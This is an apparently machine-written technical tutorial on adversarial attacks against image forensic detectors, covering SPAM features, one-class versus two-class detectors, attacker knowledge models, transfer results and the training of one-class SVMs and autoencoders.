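# Detecting adversarial images in forensics with one-class and multiple-classifier detectors

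## What an image forensic detector decides and how it can be misled

Image forensics is the branch of digital forensics that reconstructs a picture's history from the picture itself, working out which device took it, how software compressed it, and whether anyone edited it afterwards. Each of those steps leaves traces, which *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2020) groups by origin. A camera sensor leaves its own noise pattern in every shot. JPEG compression leaves marks of the rounding tables the software used. When software resizes or rotates an image, it computes new pixel values from old ones, which leaves detectable regularities among neighbouring pixels. An image forensic detector is a program that measures such traces and outputs a decision, and in most recent work it learns to do so from example images.

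The traces are often weak, so small deliberate changes to the pixels can cover them up. An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a detector misclassify it. Researchers call the study of such attacks counter-forensics. In *Counter-Forensics*, Böhme and Kirchner (2012) compare its role in forensics to that of codebreaking in cryptography, because in both fields people attack the methods to learn how far to trust them.

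### Authentic or manipulated

One simple task for a detector is to distinguish images straight from a camera from copies that software has enlarged by a factor of 1.3. This is useful because a forger who pastes part of one photograph into another often has to resize the pasted part, and traces of the resizing can reveal the forgery. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019) made this one of their three test tasks in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification*. They took 7,997 uncompressed camera images from RAISE, a public collection, and enlarged each by bicubic interpolation, which computes a new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels around it.

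The detector chooses between two statistical hypotheses. Under H0 the image is authentic, meaning that it comes from a camera with no further processing; papers also call such images "pristine" or "original". Under H1 it is manipulated, here enlarged. This sense of "authentic" is narrower than the everyday one. Böhme and Kirchner use the word only for an image that validly depicts the scene, whatever software has done to it since, so a holiday photograph enlarged for printing would still be authentic in their sense. A verdict of H1 in the example therefore means that software resized the image, and the detector cannot determine whether the picture deceives anyone.

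If the detector knew how probable the image I is under each hypothesis, the best rule would be to decide for H1 whenever

P(I | H1) / P(I | H0) > τ,

where τ is the decision threshold. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs. A trained detector computes a score that does the work of the ratio, and the analyst sets a threshold on the score.

A detector can make two kinds of error. A missed detection is a manipulated image that the detector accepts as authentic, and a false alarm is an authentic image that it reports as manipulated. Papers don't always use these terms this way. *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier*, by Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues, at one point uses "missed detection rate" for the share of camera images that a detector wrongly rejects, which is the false alarm rate.

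Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a higher score indicates that an image is more likely to have been enlarged, and that four camera images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 while four enlarged ones score 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.35 detects all the enlarged images but gives one false alarm. A threshold of 0.65 gives no false alarms but misses one enlarged image. No threshold avoids both errors, because the camera image at 0.6 scores higher than the enlarged image at 0.4.

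The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of manipulated images correctly flagged against the share of authentic images wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated image scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one. It is 1 for a detector that ranks all manipulated images above all authentic ones and 0.5 for guessing. In the toy case, the manipulated image scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.94.

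An AUC does not specify which threshold to use, and it measures performance only on the kind of images in the test. The ordinary detector that Barni and colleagues trained for the resizing task reached an AUC of 1, but when they attacked 100 enlarged images, the detector classified all 100 as authentic. The attack changed 9.5% of the pixels on average, with a mean squared error of 0.10 on the 0 to 255 scale, roughly equivalent to changing one pixel in ten by a single grey level.

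### From pixels to SPAM features

The detector receives a list of numbers, called SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix) features, that summarise how neighbouring pixels differ. Pevný, Bas and Fridrich (2010) designed these features in *Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* to find hidden messages. One common way to hide a message is to raise or lower pixel values by one, so the features had to register very small changes.

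The differences between neighbouring pixel values summarise an image more compactly than a table of how often each pair of values occurs. For 8-bit greyscale images, that table has 65,536 cells, many of them nearly always empty, and the scene influences what fills them. The differences can take only 511 values, and subtracting neighbouring pixels suppresses most of the scene. In about 10,700 images, Pevný and colleagues found that the differences are distributed much the same way whether the pixels are dark or bright, except at the brightest end.

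A row of nine pixels illustrates the calculation. The right-hand column shows the same row enlarged by a factor of 1.3, with each new pixel interpolated from its two nearest neighbours and rounded. Bicubic interpolation also computes new pixels from their neighbours, but is more complex.

| Step | Camera row | Enlarged row |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 60, 62, 61, 61, 63, 62, 62, 70, 69 | 60, 62, 61, 61, 61, 63, 62, 62, 63, 69, 69 |
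| Each pixel minus its right neighbour | −2, 1, 0, −2, 1, 0, −8, 1 | −2, 1, 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, −1, −6, 0 |
| Truncated to the range −3 to 3 | −2, 1, 0, −2, 1, 0, −3, 1 | −2, 1, 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, −1, −3, 0 |

Truncation turns the −8 into −3. Large jumps are rare and mostly come from edges in the scene, and without a limit the next step would produce far too many categories. That step counts which values occur together, three differences at a time. The camera row contains six overlapping triples: (−2, 1, 0) occurs twice and four others occur once each. With seven possible values per difference there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible triples. The procedure runs in eight directions across the image, averages the four horizontal and vertical results into one set of 343 numbers and the four diagonal results into another, and so arrives at 686 features. (Pevný and colleagues express the counts as conditional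 probabilities, such as how often a 0 follows the pair −2, 1; Barni and colleagues describe them as plain co-occurrences.)

Enlargement has changed the differences even in this row. The single jump of 8 has become a step of 1 and a step of 6, and four of the ten differences are now zero, compared with two of eight before. In one row, that could be chance. But an image of 1072 × 770 pixels, the size that Barni and colleagues used, yields more than 800,000 triples in each direction, which is enough to make such shifts measurable.

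SPAM is a family of feature sets that differ considerably. Lorch and colleagues use a version that filters the image more heavily, keeps three levels instead of seven, counts groups of four, and ends with 50 features. Barni and colleagues study different detectors based on the same idea, so the distortion figures in the two papers are not directly comparable.

### Why a two-class detector leaves room for an attacker

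A detector treats an image as a point in a space of 686 dimensions, one for each feature. A two-class detector learns a boundary between authentic and manipulated examples, and this boundary divides the whole space, including the enormous regions that contain no training images. Barni and colleagues consider a detector trained on camera images and filtered photographs that is then given a line drawing or a cartoon. The detector must still assign it to one of the two classes, and the result is close to random because it depends on where the boundary happens to lie outside the region covered by the training examples.

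The likelihood ratio has the same weakness. Suppose an image has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under H0 and 10⁻¹² under H1. The image is very unlikely under both hypotheses, but the ratio favours H0 by a thousand to one, so with equal prior odds the detector would report H0 with 99.9% confidence. Böhme and Kirchner allow a detector to return "undecidable" when no class is probable enough, but this image would pass that check too, because the calculation only compares the classes with each other.

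The detectors of Barni and colleagues are support vector machines, which score a new image by its similarity to training images. For a feature vector x the score has the form

score(x) = Σ wᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b.

Each xᵢ is a training image, and its weight wᵢ is positive for one class and negative for the other. The exponential is 1 when x equals xᵢ and falls towards 0 with distance, and γ sets how quickly it falls. Far from all the training images, every term in the sum is close to 0, which leaves only the constant b. If the threshold is zero, the sign of b, which is a by-product of training, decides the class of all images that far away.

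An attacker who wants an enlarged image accepted as a camera image only has to move it across the nearest part of the detector's boundary, even if the result does not resemble a camera image. In their resizing test, Barni and colleagues showed the same 100 attacked images to two further detectors. One, trained only on camera images, accepted one of them. The other, trained only on enlarged images, still recognised 92. So the attack had moved most of the images only slightly away from other enlarged images and nowhere near the camera images. It seems to have exploited the empty space just across the boundary, rather than the distant empty space that diagrams of the problem tend to show. The set-up favoured this result, because the attack stopped as soon as it had crossed the boundary and the experimenters had deliberately given the detector trained on enlarged images a large region.

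### The closed region and what it costs

A one-class detector learns from only one kind of image, here authentic ones, and rejects anything unlike them. All the weights in the formula above are now positive, so b has to be negative, or the detector would accept every input. Far from the training images, the score falls to b and the detector rejects the input. The acceptance region, the set of inputs that pass as authentic, is therefore closed around the authentic images, with the empty space outside it. An attacker has to move the manipulated image in among the authentic ones, which should take a larger change.

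That last step is mostly an expectation, because Barni and colleagues did not attack a one-class detector on its own. The 1% acceptance rate comes from images optimised against a different detector.

Training a detector without enlarged images makes it less accurate, because it cannot learn which small differences reveal enlargement and so cannot place its boundary where camera images and enlarged images come closest. A large acceptance region lets in some enlarged images, while a small one excludes some unusual camera images. The table gives the results of Barni and colleagues for resizing, with no attack. The last column shows their combined one-and-a-half-class classifier, which feeds the scores of one two-class and two one-class detectors to a final one-class detector.

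| Test | Two-class | One-class (authentic) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images (AUC) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| JPEG quality 95 (accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| JPEG quality 85 (accuracy) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Weakest added noise (accuracy) | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Strongest added noise (accuracy) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The one-class detector is only slightly less accurate than the two-class detector on clean images. The gap grows when the images are saved as JPEG files, as most photographs in circulation are. All the training images were uncompressed, so a compressed camera image differs somewhat from them and can easily fall outside the closed region that the one-class detector accepts. At the strongest noise level, however, the one-class detector was the more accurate of the two. Lorch and colleagues, using a smaller feature set and image patches of 512 × 512 pixels, measured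 an accuracy of 0.9956 for the one-class detector and 1.0 for the two-class one. The loss in accuracy evidently depends a good deal on the features and the images, so anyone building such a detector has to measure it on their own material.

A small closed region around the camera images also protects only against forgeries being accepted as authentic. *On the Security of Image Manipulation Forensics* (2015) argues that security against forced false alarms is equally important, though rarely studied. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph needs to alter it so that it falls outside the authentic region, and a small region, if anything, makes that easier.

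### Resisting an attack and flagging one

A defence can aim to resist attacks by making manipulated images harder to pass off as authentic. The detector still decides between H0 and H1, and the defence is judged by how many attacked images get through and how much distortion the attacker had to accept. A defence can also aim to flag attacks by deciding whether someone has altered an image to fool a detector. It is then judged by how many attacked images it catches and how often it flags images that nobody attacked.

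A detector built to resist attacks and one built to flag them should give different outputs for the same image. If an image has been enlarged but not attacked, the first should report it as manipulated and the second should not flag it. If the enlarged image is also adversarial, the first detector succeeds by returning "manipulated", even though the analyst learns nothing about the attack.

Hiding one trace usually disturbs another. Lorch and colleagues cite work by Kirchner and Chakraborty on attacks that restore the first-digit statistics of JPEG data and in doing so disturb the second-digit statistics. They describe how an analyst can either build a separate detector for such side effects or harden the original detector by adding the relevant measurements.

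One-class detectors make it easy to confuse resisting attacks with detecting them, because they reject whatever is unfamiliar. An adversarial image, a cartoon and a heavily compressed photograph may all fall outside the closed region, and the analyst cannot tell from the rejection alone which it is, or even whether the image was manipulated. Resistance can still help detection. Barni and colleagues assume that an attacker who knows the entire system always succeeds eventually, so resistance can only increase the distortion needed, and Lorch and colleagues expect larger distortions to improve the defender's chances of spotting the adversarial image.

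## Deciding which attacker to defend against

Few attackers know the entire system, and a defence that fails against one who does may still stop many of the others. In *Wild Patterns*, a review of research on attacks against machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe an attacker by goal, knowledge of the detector and capability to change its input. A designer who does not specify these can easily overestimate a detector's security from a test. In 2013, for example, Šrndić and Laskov tried the most aggressive attack they could think of on a detector of malicious PDF files, and only 0.025% of the files got past it. But the attack suited simpler, linear detectors, and this one was a support vector machine with exponential terms, like the forensic ones described earlier. Biggio, Roli and others then worked out how to attack this kind of support vector machine by following the slope of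 its score, and Šrndić and Laskov used that method to evade PDF detectors of the kind they had thought safe.

### Passing off a fake or discrediting a photograph

Most forgers want the detector to accept a manipulated image as authentic. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) therefore attacked only manipulated images in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*. An attacker may instead want to make an authentic image look manipulated, for instance to disown an embarrassing photograph.

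A detector with more than two possible answers can make errors that don't help a forger. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked one detector that identifies which program generated an image. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector classified the image as real, not if it identified the wrong program.

Whether it is easier to pass off generated images as real or real images as generated depends on the detector. In their main experiment, Carlini and Farid attacked a two-class detector of generated images by flipping the lowest bit of selected pixels, which changes a value by one level. Flipping 1% of the pixels was enough to pass off half of the generated images as real, while making half of the real images look generated required flipping just under 7%.

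With a closed region around authentic images, by contrast, it should be harder to pass off a forgery as authentic than to get an authentic image rejected. Suppose a detector accepts every feature vector within a distance of 1 from some centre, and that an authentic image lies at 0.8 and a forgery at 3. The forger has to move the forgery by at least 2, in a direction within about 19 degrees of the line to the centre. In a space of 686 dimensions, a random direction almost never falls within that angle. Someone who wants to discredit the authentic image only has to move it outwards by just over 0.2. Any step longer than 1.8 will take it out of the region whatever the direction, so ordinary JPEG compression may be enough.

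Even against forgers, a closed region offers only limited protection. Biggio and Roli describe a robot's object-recognition system that rejected inputs lying far from its training images. This worked when the distortion was small, though it caused some extra errors on unattacked images. With more distortion, the attacked images had features indistinguishable from those of genuine members of the wrong class.

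### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge of a detector into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four, so the attack becomes an optimisation problem. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) describes this problem as finding the misclassified image closest to the original forgery.

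An attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the type of detector but has neither its training data nor its parameters. They can collect similar images, train a substitute detector, known as a surrogate, and attack that instead. This works if the attack transfers, meaning that an adversarial image made against the surrogate also fools the target.

Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge. Someone who knows what a detector is for can guess roughly which images it was trained on, and knows that its input is pixels. In practice, then, an attacker knows at least that a detector exists and what it is meant to detect. An attacker who can submit images and see the results learns more, and sometimes doesn't need an adversarial image. Carlini and Farid point out that if a website's detector catches 90% of generated portraits, someone who keeps uploading different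 ones will need ten attempts on average to get one through.

An attacker's chance to study a detector also depends on timing. A forger can test images against a detector that a social network already uses, but when a fact-checker runs a new detector on old news photographs, the makers of any forgeries could not have tested against it. Carlini and Farid add that this helps little online, where a false picture has most of its effect within hours.

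### What the attacker can change

An attack usually computes fractional changes, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the attack changes a pixel from 120 to 120.3, saving the file rounds it back to 120. This rounding erased the smallest changes that Carlini and Farid computed when they saved the images as PNG files, even though PNG compression is lossless. They then limited the attack to changes of one whole level, and the images still fooled the detector after saving, even as JPEG files. Nowroozi and colleagues cite an attack by Tondi that produces whole-number images directly.

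The attacker may not control what happens to an image after releasing it. Many websites recompress uploads, and *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) lists lossy compression as a defence because it tends to remove small adversarial changes. A defender who relies on this has to be sure that every image is compressed and that the attacker has not prepared for it.

The remaining limit is on how much the attacker may distort the image. Without one, testing a detector against attack would be meaningless, because the attacker could replace the forgery with a real photograph. Some papers limit the mean squared error and others limit the largest change to any single pixel, and the two can allow very different amounts of distortion. A limit of 16 levels per pixel allows a mean squared error of up to 256, while the resizing attack described earlier needed only 0.10.

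All of this concerns an attacker who alters only the image under examination. An attacker who can also add images to the training data, which is called poisoning, requires different defences.

### The safety margin

An attack that stops as soon as the detector's output changes leaves the image just across the decision boundary. A slightly different detector, or another round of compression, may restore the original classification. An attacker who expects this can push the image further past the boundary. This extra distance, called the safety margin, makes the attack more reliable but distorts the image more.

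Li and colleagues measured the exchange. Their detectors were neural networks with one raw output for "authentic" and one for "manipulated", and a higher output indicates stronger support for that class. They let an attack on a manipulated image stop only when

z(authentic) − z(manipulated) > c,

where c is the required margin. They used the raw outputs because the final score, which runs from 0 to 1, flattens out away from the boundary and gives the attack no slope to follow. The table shows one of their tests, in which they attacked a network that detects median filtering (a smoothing operation) and showed the results to a second network with a different architecture. The error figures are conversions from the signal-to-noise ratios that they report.

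| Margin c | Attacked images that also fooled the second network | Approximate mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 0.008 |
| 12 | 50.6% | 0.23 |
| 12.5 | 70.1% | 0.46 |
| 13 | 91.2% | 1.0 |

A mean squared error of 1.0 corresponds to changing every pixel by a single grey level, so this attacker gets the higher success rate with very little change to the image. Resizing was harder, and the largest margins there raised transfer from at most 2% to between 52% and 84%, with a typical change of about eight levels per pixel. The values of c depend on the scale of a network's outputs, so a margin of 13 on one network may be equivalent to 100 on another.

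### Laundering

Laundering means putting an image through ordinary processing to weaken its forensic traces. The forger might recompress it, filter it, or photograph it from a screen. Unlike an adversarial attack, laundering requires no model of the detector and no optimisation, and the forger can use the same steps on every image.

Carlini and Farid report that resizing, cropping or recompression often lowers the share of generated images that a detector catches by more than ten percentage points. But the AUC of the main detector they attacked fell only from 0.97 to a little above 0.94 after compression and blurring, because its designers had included compressed and blurred images in the training data. The same detector failed under adversarial attack, so good results on compressed or blurred images are no evidence that a detector can resist adversarial ones.

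A newer form of laundering feeds a generated image into an image generator, which produces a near copy with different traces. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) report in *Ghosts Beneath Textures* that their detector still caught 95.2% of images laundered this way. The image generator gives the forger no information about the detector.

### Early evidence on transfer

The belief that forensic attacks transfer poorly goes back largely to Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*. They trained networks to detect median filtering and resizing, attacked 500 images at a time, and tested the attacked images on networks with a different architecture, different training images or both. Most attacks failed to transfer. In one resizing test, using the gentler of two attack settings, only 4.9% of the attacked images fooled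 a network with the same architecture but trained on images from other cameras.

With the stronger setting, however, 69% of the attacks transferred, and in two other comparisons between training sets the figure was 85% and 94%. The stronger attack changed pixels by about 2.5 levels on average, which left visible marks in smooth areas. Transfer also depended on direction, since reversing the roles of the two networks in the resizing test lowered the success rate from 69% to 0.2%. Later authors sometimes left out these exceptions. For example, Nowroozi and colleagues describe the 2018 paper in their survey as proof that such attacks do not transfer.

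Carlini and Farid's result for generated images is more worrying. The table gives the AUC of the main detector they attacked, before and after each attack.

| Attack | Access to the detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit flipped in 40% of pixels | Full | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Lowest bit flipped in any or all pixels | Full | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| One visible patch of 24 × 24 pixels, the same for every image | Full | 0.97 | 0.085 |
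| One change to the generator's internal settings | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Adversarial images made against a surrogate | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

An AUC of 0.22 is far worse than guessing. In 78% of pairs of one real and one generated image, the detector rated the generated image as more likely to be real. The attacker had no access to the target detector and built a smaller, less accurate surrogate, with an AUC of only 0.85 on unattacked images. But the surrogate was quite similar to the target, since both were ResNets trained to recognise images from the same generator, ProGAN.

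Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, found that an attack designed on one network can fail against a nearly identical one. They trained six architectures on the same images, each with three different sets of classes. The first set had two classes (unaltered and manipulated), and the second had four (unaltered, noise, blur and median filtering). The third divided each manipulation by strength, for a total of 16 classes. An attacker who knew everything except which set the target network used tried to get 6,000 manipulated image patches classified as unaltered, a class in all three sets.

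A standard gradient attack succeeded in 87% to 98% of cases on average, depending on the version, against the network it was made for. It never succeeded against the same architecture with different classes, in any of 36 combinations. A second attack, which trained a network to imitate unaltered images, did better but averaged under 26% in every direction of transfer. This suggests that an analyst could make these attacks less effective simply by keeping the class definitions secret. However, the experiment tested each attack at only one strength, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a wider safety margin would let more images fool the other network.

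### RAID: attacking seven detectors at once

An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use can attack several together. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, did this to build a public test set of 216,000 adversarial images. They started with 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 images from four text-to-image models, and altered each one with three attack methods at three distortion limits. Their main method looks for the change δ that maximises

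(1/7) Σ Lₘ(x + δ), with no pixel value changing by more than the limit.

Here x is the image and Lₘ is the error of detector m. A change that exploits a weakness unique to one detector raises only one of the seven terms, so the search favours changes that exploit shared weaknesses.

RAID defines an attack's "success" as the relative fall in the detector's AUC, not the share of images that evade detection. A drop from 0.78 to 0.15 is therefore a success of about 81%. Eddoubi and colleagues also altered both kinds of image, pushing generated ones towards "real" and real ones towards "generated". A forger can change only the forgery, so would lower the AUC by less.

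To imitate an attacker who doesn't know the target, they left out each of the seven detectors in turn, attacked the other six and tested the one left out. With changes limited to 16/255, or 16 grey levels, attack success ranged from 54.7% to 97.6%. Attacks on a single detector transferred much less evenly. Three of the detectors build on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and attacks on any one of them succeeded at least 77.6% of the time against the other two. The same attacks succeeded at most 5.5% of the time against two ResNet detectors. Attacks on either of those ResNet detectors succeeded more than 93% of the time against the other, which is consistent with Carlini and Farid's ResNet-to-ResNet result.

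The harder test used detectors that were not used in the attack. The table shows results for the five that other groups had trained independently, again at 16/255.

| Detector | AUC before | AUC after | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% |
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% |

Attacks succeeded less often, between 12.6% and 27.7% of the time, against four simpler detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues trained themselves. For comparison, random noise within the same limits as the attacks had a "success" rate of 9.8% to 15.9% on the original seven detectors. Nobody reports the noise figure for the other nine detectors, so sensitivity to noise of any kind may explain some of the damage to Effort, AIDE and DDD, though it cannot explain the results for DDA or OmniAID.

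The distortion is also considerable. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call changes of this size imperceptible, and they did not design their images to survive compression. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered attack success rates against the CLIP-based detectors from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%. It had much less effect on attack success against the ResNet detectors.

They also tried two commercial services on 50 real photographs and on 50 generated images with and without the attack. Sightengine recognised 66% of the generated images before the attack and none afterwards. HIVE recognised 60% before and 44% afterwards, a difference of only eight images. Both services recognised every real photograph, but a forger would have got more than a third of the generated images past either service without using the attack.

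RAID's single-detector results support the earlier view that an adversarial image made with a small change against one detector will often fail against a detector of a different design. That view no longer holds for an attacker who combines several surrogates and accepts more distortion. The early experiments mostly tested detectors of filtering and resizing, though, which is a different task from RAID's. RAID also does not show how well the joint attack would move an image into a closed region around authentic ones, because all seven detectors in that attack are two-class detectors.

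### Matching the defence to the attacker

Designers now sometimes state which attacker they are defending against. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the common detector designs and can train surrogates, but never sees the target detector or its decisions. Under such attacks, their detector caught 88.1% of the generated images, and 81.6% at the largest distortion. They exclude attackers with full access and attacks optimised against their own detector, so these figures don't show how well it would work once published.

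The table lists the attackers roughly in order of how much they know, followed by the one with the opposite goal. The randomised features in one row are features that the analyst secretly picks at random.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Defence this leaves possible | Defence this defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderer | That a detector may be in use | Training on compressed, resized and filtered images | Reliance on traces that ordinary processing removes |
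| Repeat uploader | The verdict on each submitted image | A limit on attempts | Any detector that misses a steady share of fakes |
| Attacker with one surrogate | The task, and perhaps the type of detector | A different architecture or secret class definitions | Secrecy about the parameters, if the surrogate is similar enough |
| Attacker with several surrogates and a wide safety margin | The task and the common designs | Forcing larger distortion and looking for its traces | Secrecy about which common design is in use |
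| Attacker who lacks only a secret random choice | Algorithm, training data and the full list of candidate features | Randomised features | A fixed detector with published features |
| Attacker with perfect knowledge | Features, trained model and every defence | Raising the distortion that an attack needs | Everything that depends on secrecy |
| Attacker who wants to discredit an authentic image | Any of the above | A detector tested against forced false alarms | A region closed around authentic images |

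## Training a one-class detector on authentic images

Training a one-class detector requires choosing where the region of accepted images ends, without any manipulated images as a guide. For a one-class support vector machine, this means setting the parameters ν (nu), which limits the share of training images that may fall outside the region, and γ (gamma), which controls how tightly the region follows the training images.

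### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf and colleagues described the method in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001). It measures the similarity of two images, given as feature vectors x and x′, with the Gaussian kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

which is the exponential term from the earlier score formula. Using it is equivalent to placing every image on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in a new space with far more dimensions. If φ(x) is the position of x on that sphere, the kernel gives the dot product of φ(x) and φ(x′), so similar images lie close together. A flat cut through the sphere can then separate a cap that contains most of the training images from everything else. The farther the cut lies from the centre, the smaller the cap. With n training images, the method minimises

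½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training image i.

Here w gives the direction of the cut, and ρ/‖w‖ is its distance from the centre. Each ξᵢ measures how far training image i falls short of the cut, and is 0 for an image inside the cap. The first two terms push the cut outwards, while the last adds a penalty for every image left behind. A small ν makes that penalty high. The solution gives a score,

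score(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − ρ,

and the detector accepts x as authentic if the score is at least 0. This is the support vector machine formula given earlier, with αᵢ as the positive weights and −ρ as the negative constant b.

At most a fraction ν of the training images can fall outside the region. The weights of the n training images add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn). An image inside the region has a weight of 0, one outside has the maximum weight, and one exactly on the boundary can have any weight from 0 to the maximum. Since each image outside contributes 1/(νn) to a total of 1, there can be at most νn of them.

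Suppose an analyst trains on 200 camera images with ν = 0.05. Then νn is 10 and the maximum weight is 0.1. The training might turn out like this:

| Position of the training image | Number of images | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the region | 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| On the boundary | 5 | 0.06 on average | 0.3 |
| Inside the region | 188 | 0 | 0 |

At most ten images can lie outside, because the weights of eleven would add up to 1.1, which is more than the total of 1. At least ten images must have some weight, or the total would not reach 1. In this example twelve images have weight, and the analyst could delete the other 188 after training without changing any decisions.

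The 5% limit applies only to the training images, and the wrong γ can make it meaningless. If γ is extremely large, each image resembles only itself. All 200 weights are then 1/200, or 0.005, so each training image scores 0.005 before ρ is subtracted. Since ρ is also 0.005, every training image lies on the boundary, not outside it, and the detector satisfies the limit. But a new camera image scores about −0.005 after the subtraction, so the detector rejects almost every new photograph.

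If γ is very small, exp(−γd²) is approximately 1 − γd², where d is the distance between two images, and the region becomes a ball around a weighted average of the training images. If the photographs come from two cameras and form two separate groups, the ball also covers the gap between the groups, where a forgery might fall.

An analyst without manipulated images can still choose a sensible γ by holding out some authentic images from training. As γ increases, the region tightens, and the detector eventually rejects clearly more than 5% of the held-out images. A value just below that point gives the tightest region that still generalises. The held-out images also give a fairer estimate of the false alarm rate than ν does, though only for photographs of the same kind, as the earlier JPEG results showed. Estimating missed detections still requires manipulated images.

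### Autoencoders trained on authentic images

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder E compresses an image, or its features, into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder D tries to rebuild the original from that list. Training on authentic images minimises the reconstruction error

error(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

The short list cannot hold everything in an image, so the networks learn to rely on regularities that authentic images share. A forged region may lack those regularities, in which case the decoder rebuilds it badly and the detector flags the large error. The threshold can come from authentic images alone, for instance the error that only 5% of them exceed.

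Forensic researchers turned to this approach where they had no useful collection of forgeries. In *Autoencoder with Recurrent Neural Networks for Video Forgery Detection* (2017), D'Avino and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a few authentic frames and looked for material that it reconstructed badly, using a recurrent network to account for how frames follow one another. The analyst must know that the training frames are authentic but doesn't need examples of the forger's methods. Satellite pictures differ from consumer photographs in their sensors and processing, so existing forensic tools transfer poorly to them. In *Satellite Image Forgery Detection and Localization Using GAN and One-Class Classifier* (2018), Yarlagadda and colleagues worked on satellite pictures in which someone had added or removed an object. They first trained networks to describe authentic satellite images compactly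 and then fitted a one-class support vector machine to the descriptions.

That second step addresses a weakness of the reconstruction error, which can be low even for an image that doesn't resemble the training data. Consider a simple autoencoder that compresses two features into one by projecting each point onto a straight line. If the authentic images lie along the line between −1 and 1, the autoencoder reconstructs them well, but it reconstructs a point at 1,000 on the same line just as well. A one-class support vector machine on the compressed description rejects that point because it is far from any authentic image. Neural networks are less regular than this example, but the same weakness applies.

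### A theoretical case for authentic images alone

Under certain assumptions, leaving manipulated images out of the training data does not make a detector less effective. Barni and Tondi (2014) present the argument in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* as a game between a defender and an attacker, called the source identification game.

The defender must decide whether a sequence of n symbols, such as pixel values, came from source X (H0, authentic) or source Y (H1, manipulated). Each source draws its symbols independently from a finite set, with probabilities P_X for X and P_Y for Y, which the defender and the attacker both know. The defender may use only first-order statistics, meaning how often each value occurs but not where. The defender also fixes λ in advance and must keep the false alarm probability at or below 2^(−λn). The attacker may alter a sequence from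 Y as long as the average distortion per symbol does not exceed L_max. The defender tries to minimise missed detections, while the attacker tries to maximise them.

The defender's best strategy is to accept a sequence with histogram P whenever

D(P‖P_X) < λ − |𝒳| log(n + 1)/n,

where |𝒳| is the number of possible values and D(P‖P_X) = Σ P(a) log [P(a)/P_X(a)], with logarithms to base 2. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. Neither P_Y nor L_max appears in the rule. The same acceptance region is therefore best whatever manipulation the forger used and whatever the attack does afterwards.

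The reason is the limit on false alarms. Source X produces a histogram P with a probability of roughly 2^(−nD(P‖P_X)), so rejecting even one histogram whose divergence is clearly below λ would break the limit. Every permissible detector must therefore accept all the histograms near P_X. The optimal one accepts only these, because a larger acceptance region could only help the attacker. For long sequences, it can reject all the others without breaking the limit, because the number of possible histograms grows much more slowly than 2^(λn).

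Suppose a detector looks only at the lowest bit of each pixel, half of these bits are ones in authentic images, and some manipulation raises the share to 70%. With λ = 0.029 and a very long sequence, the detector accepts any image with between about 40% and 60% ones. The attacker has to bring the share down from 70% to 60%, which means changing one pixel in ten by a single grey level, for a mean squared error of 0.1. As λ approaches 0, the acceptance region shrinks towards 50%, and the attacker has to change one pixel in five, for a mean squared error of 0.2. Barni and Tondi call this limiting value the security margin. A detector restricted to these statistics can make both false alarms and missed detections vanishingly rare if the attacker has to stay below the margin, but not if the attacker may exceed it. In general, the security margin equals the earth mover distance between P_X and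 P_Y, which is the least total change needed to turn one histogram into the other.

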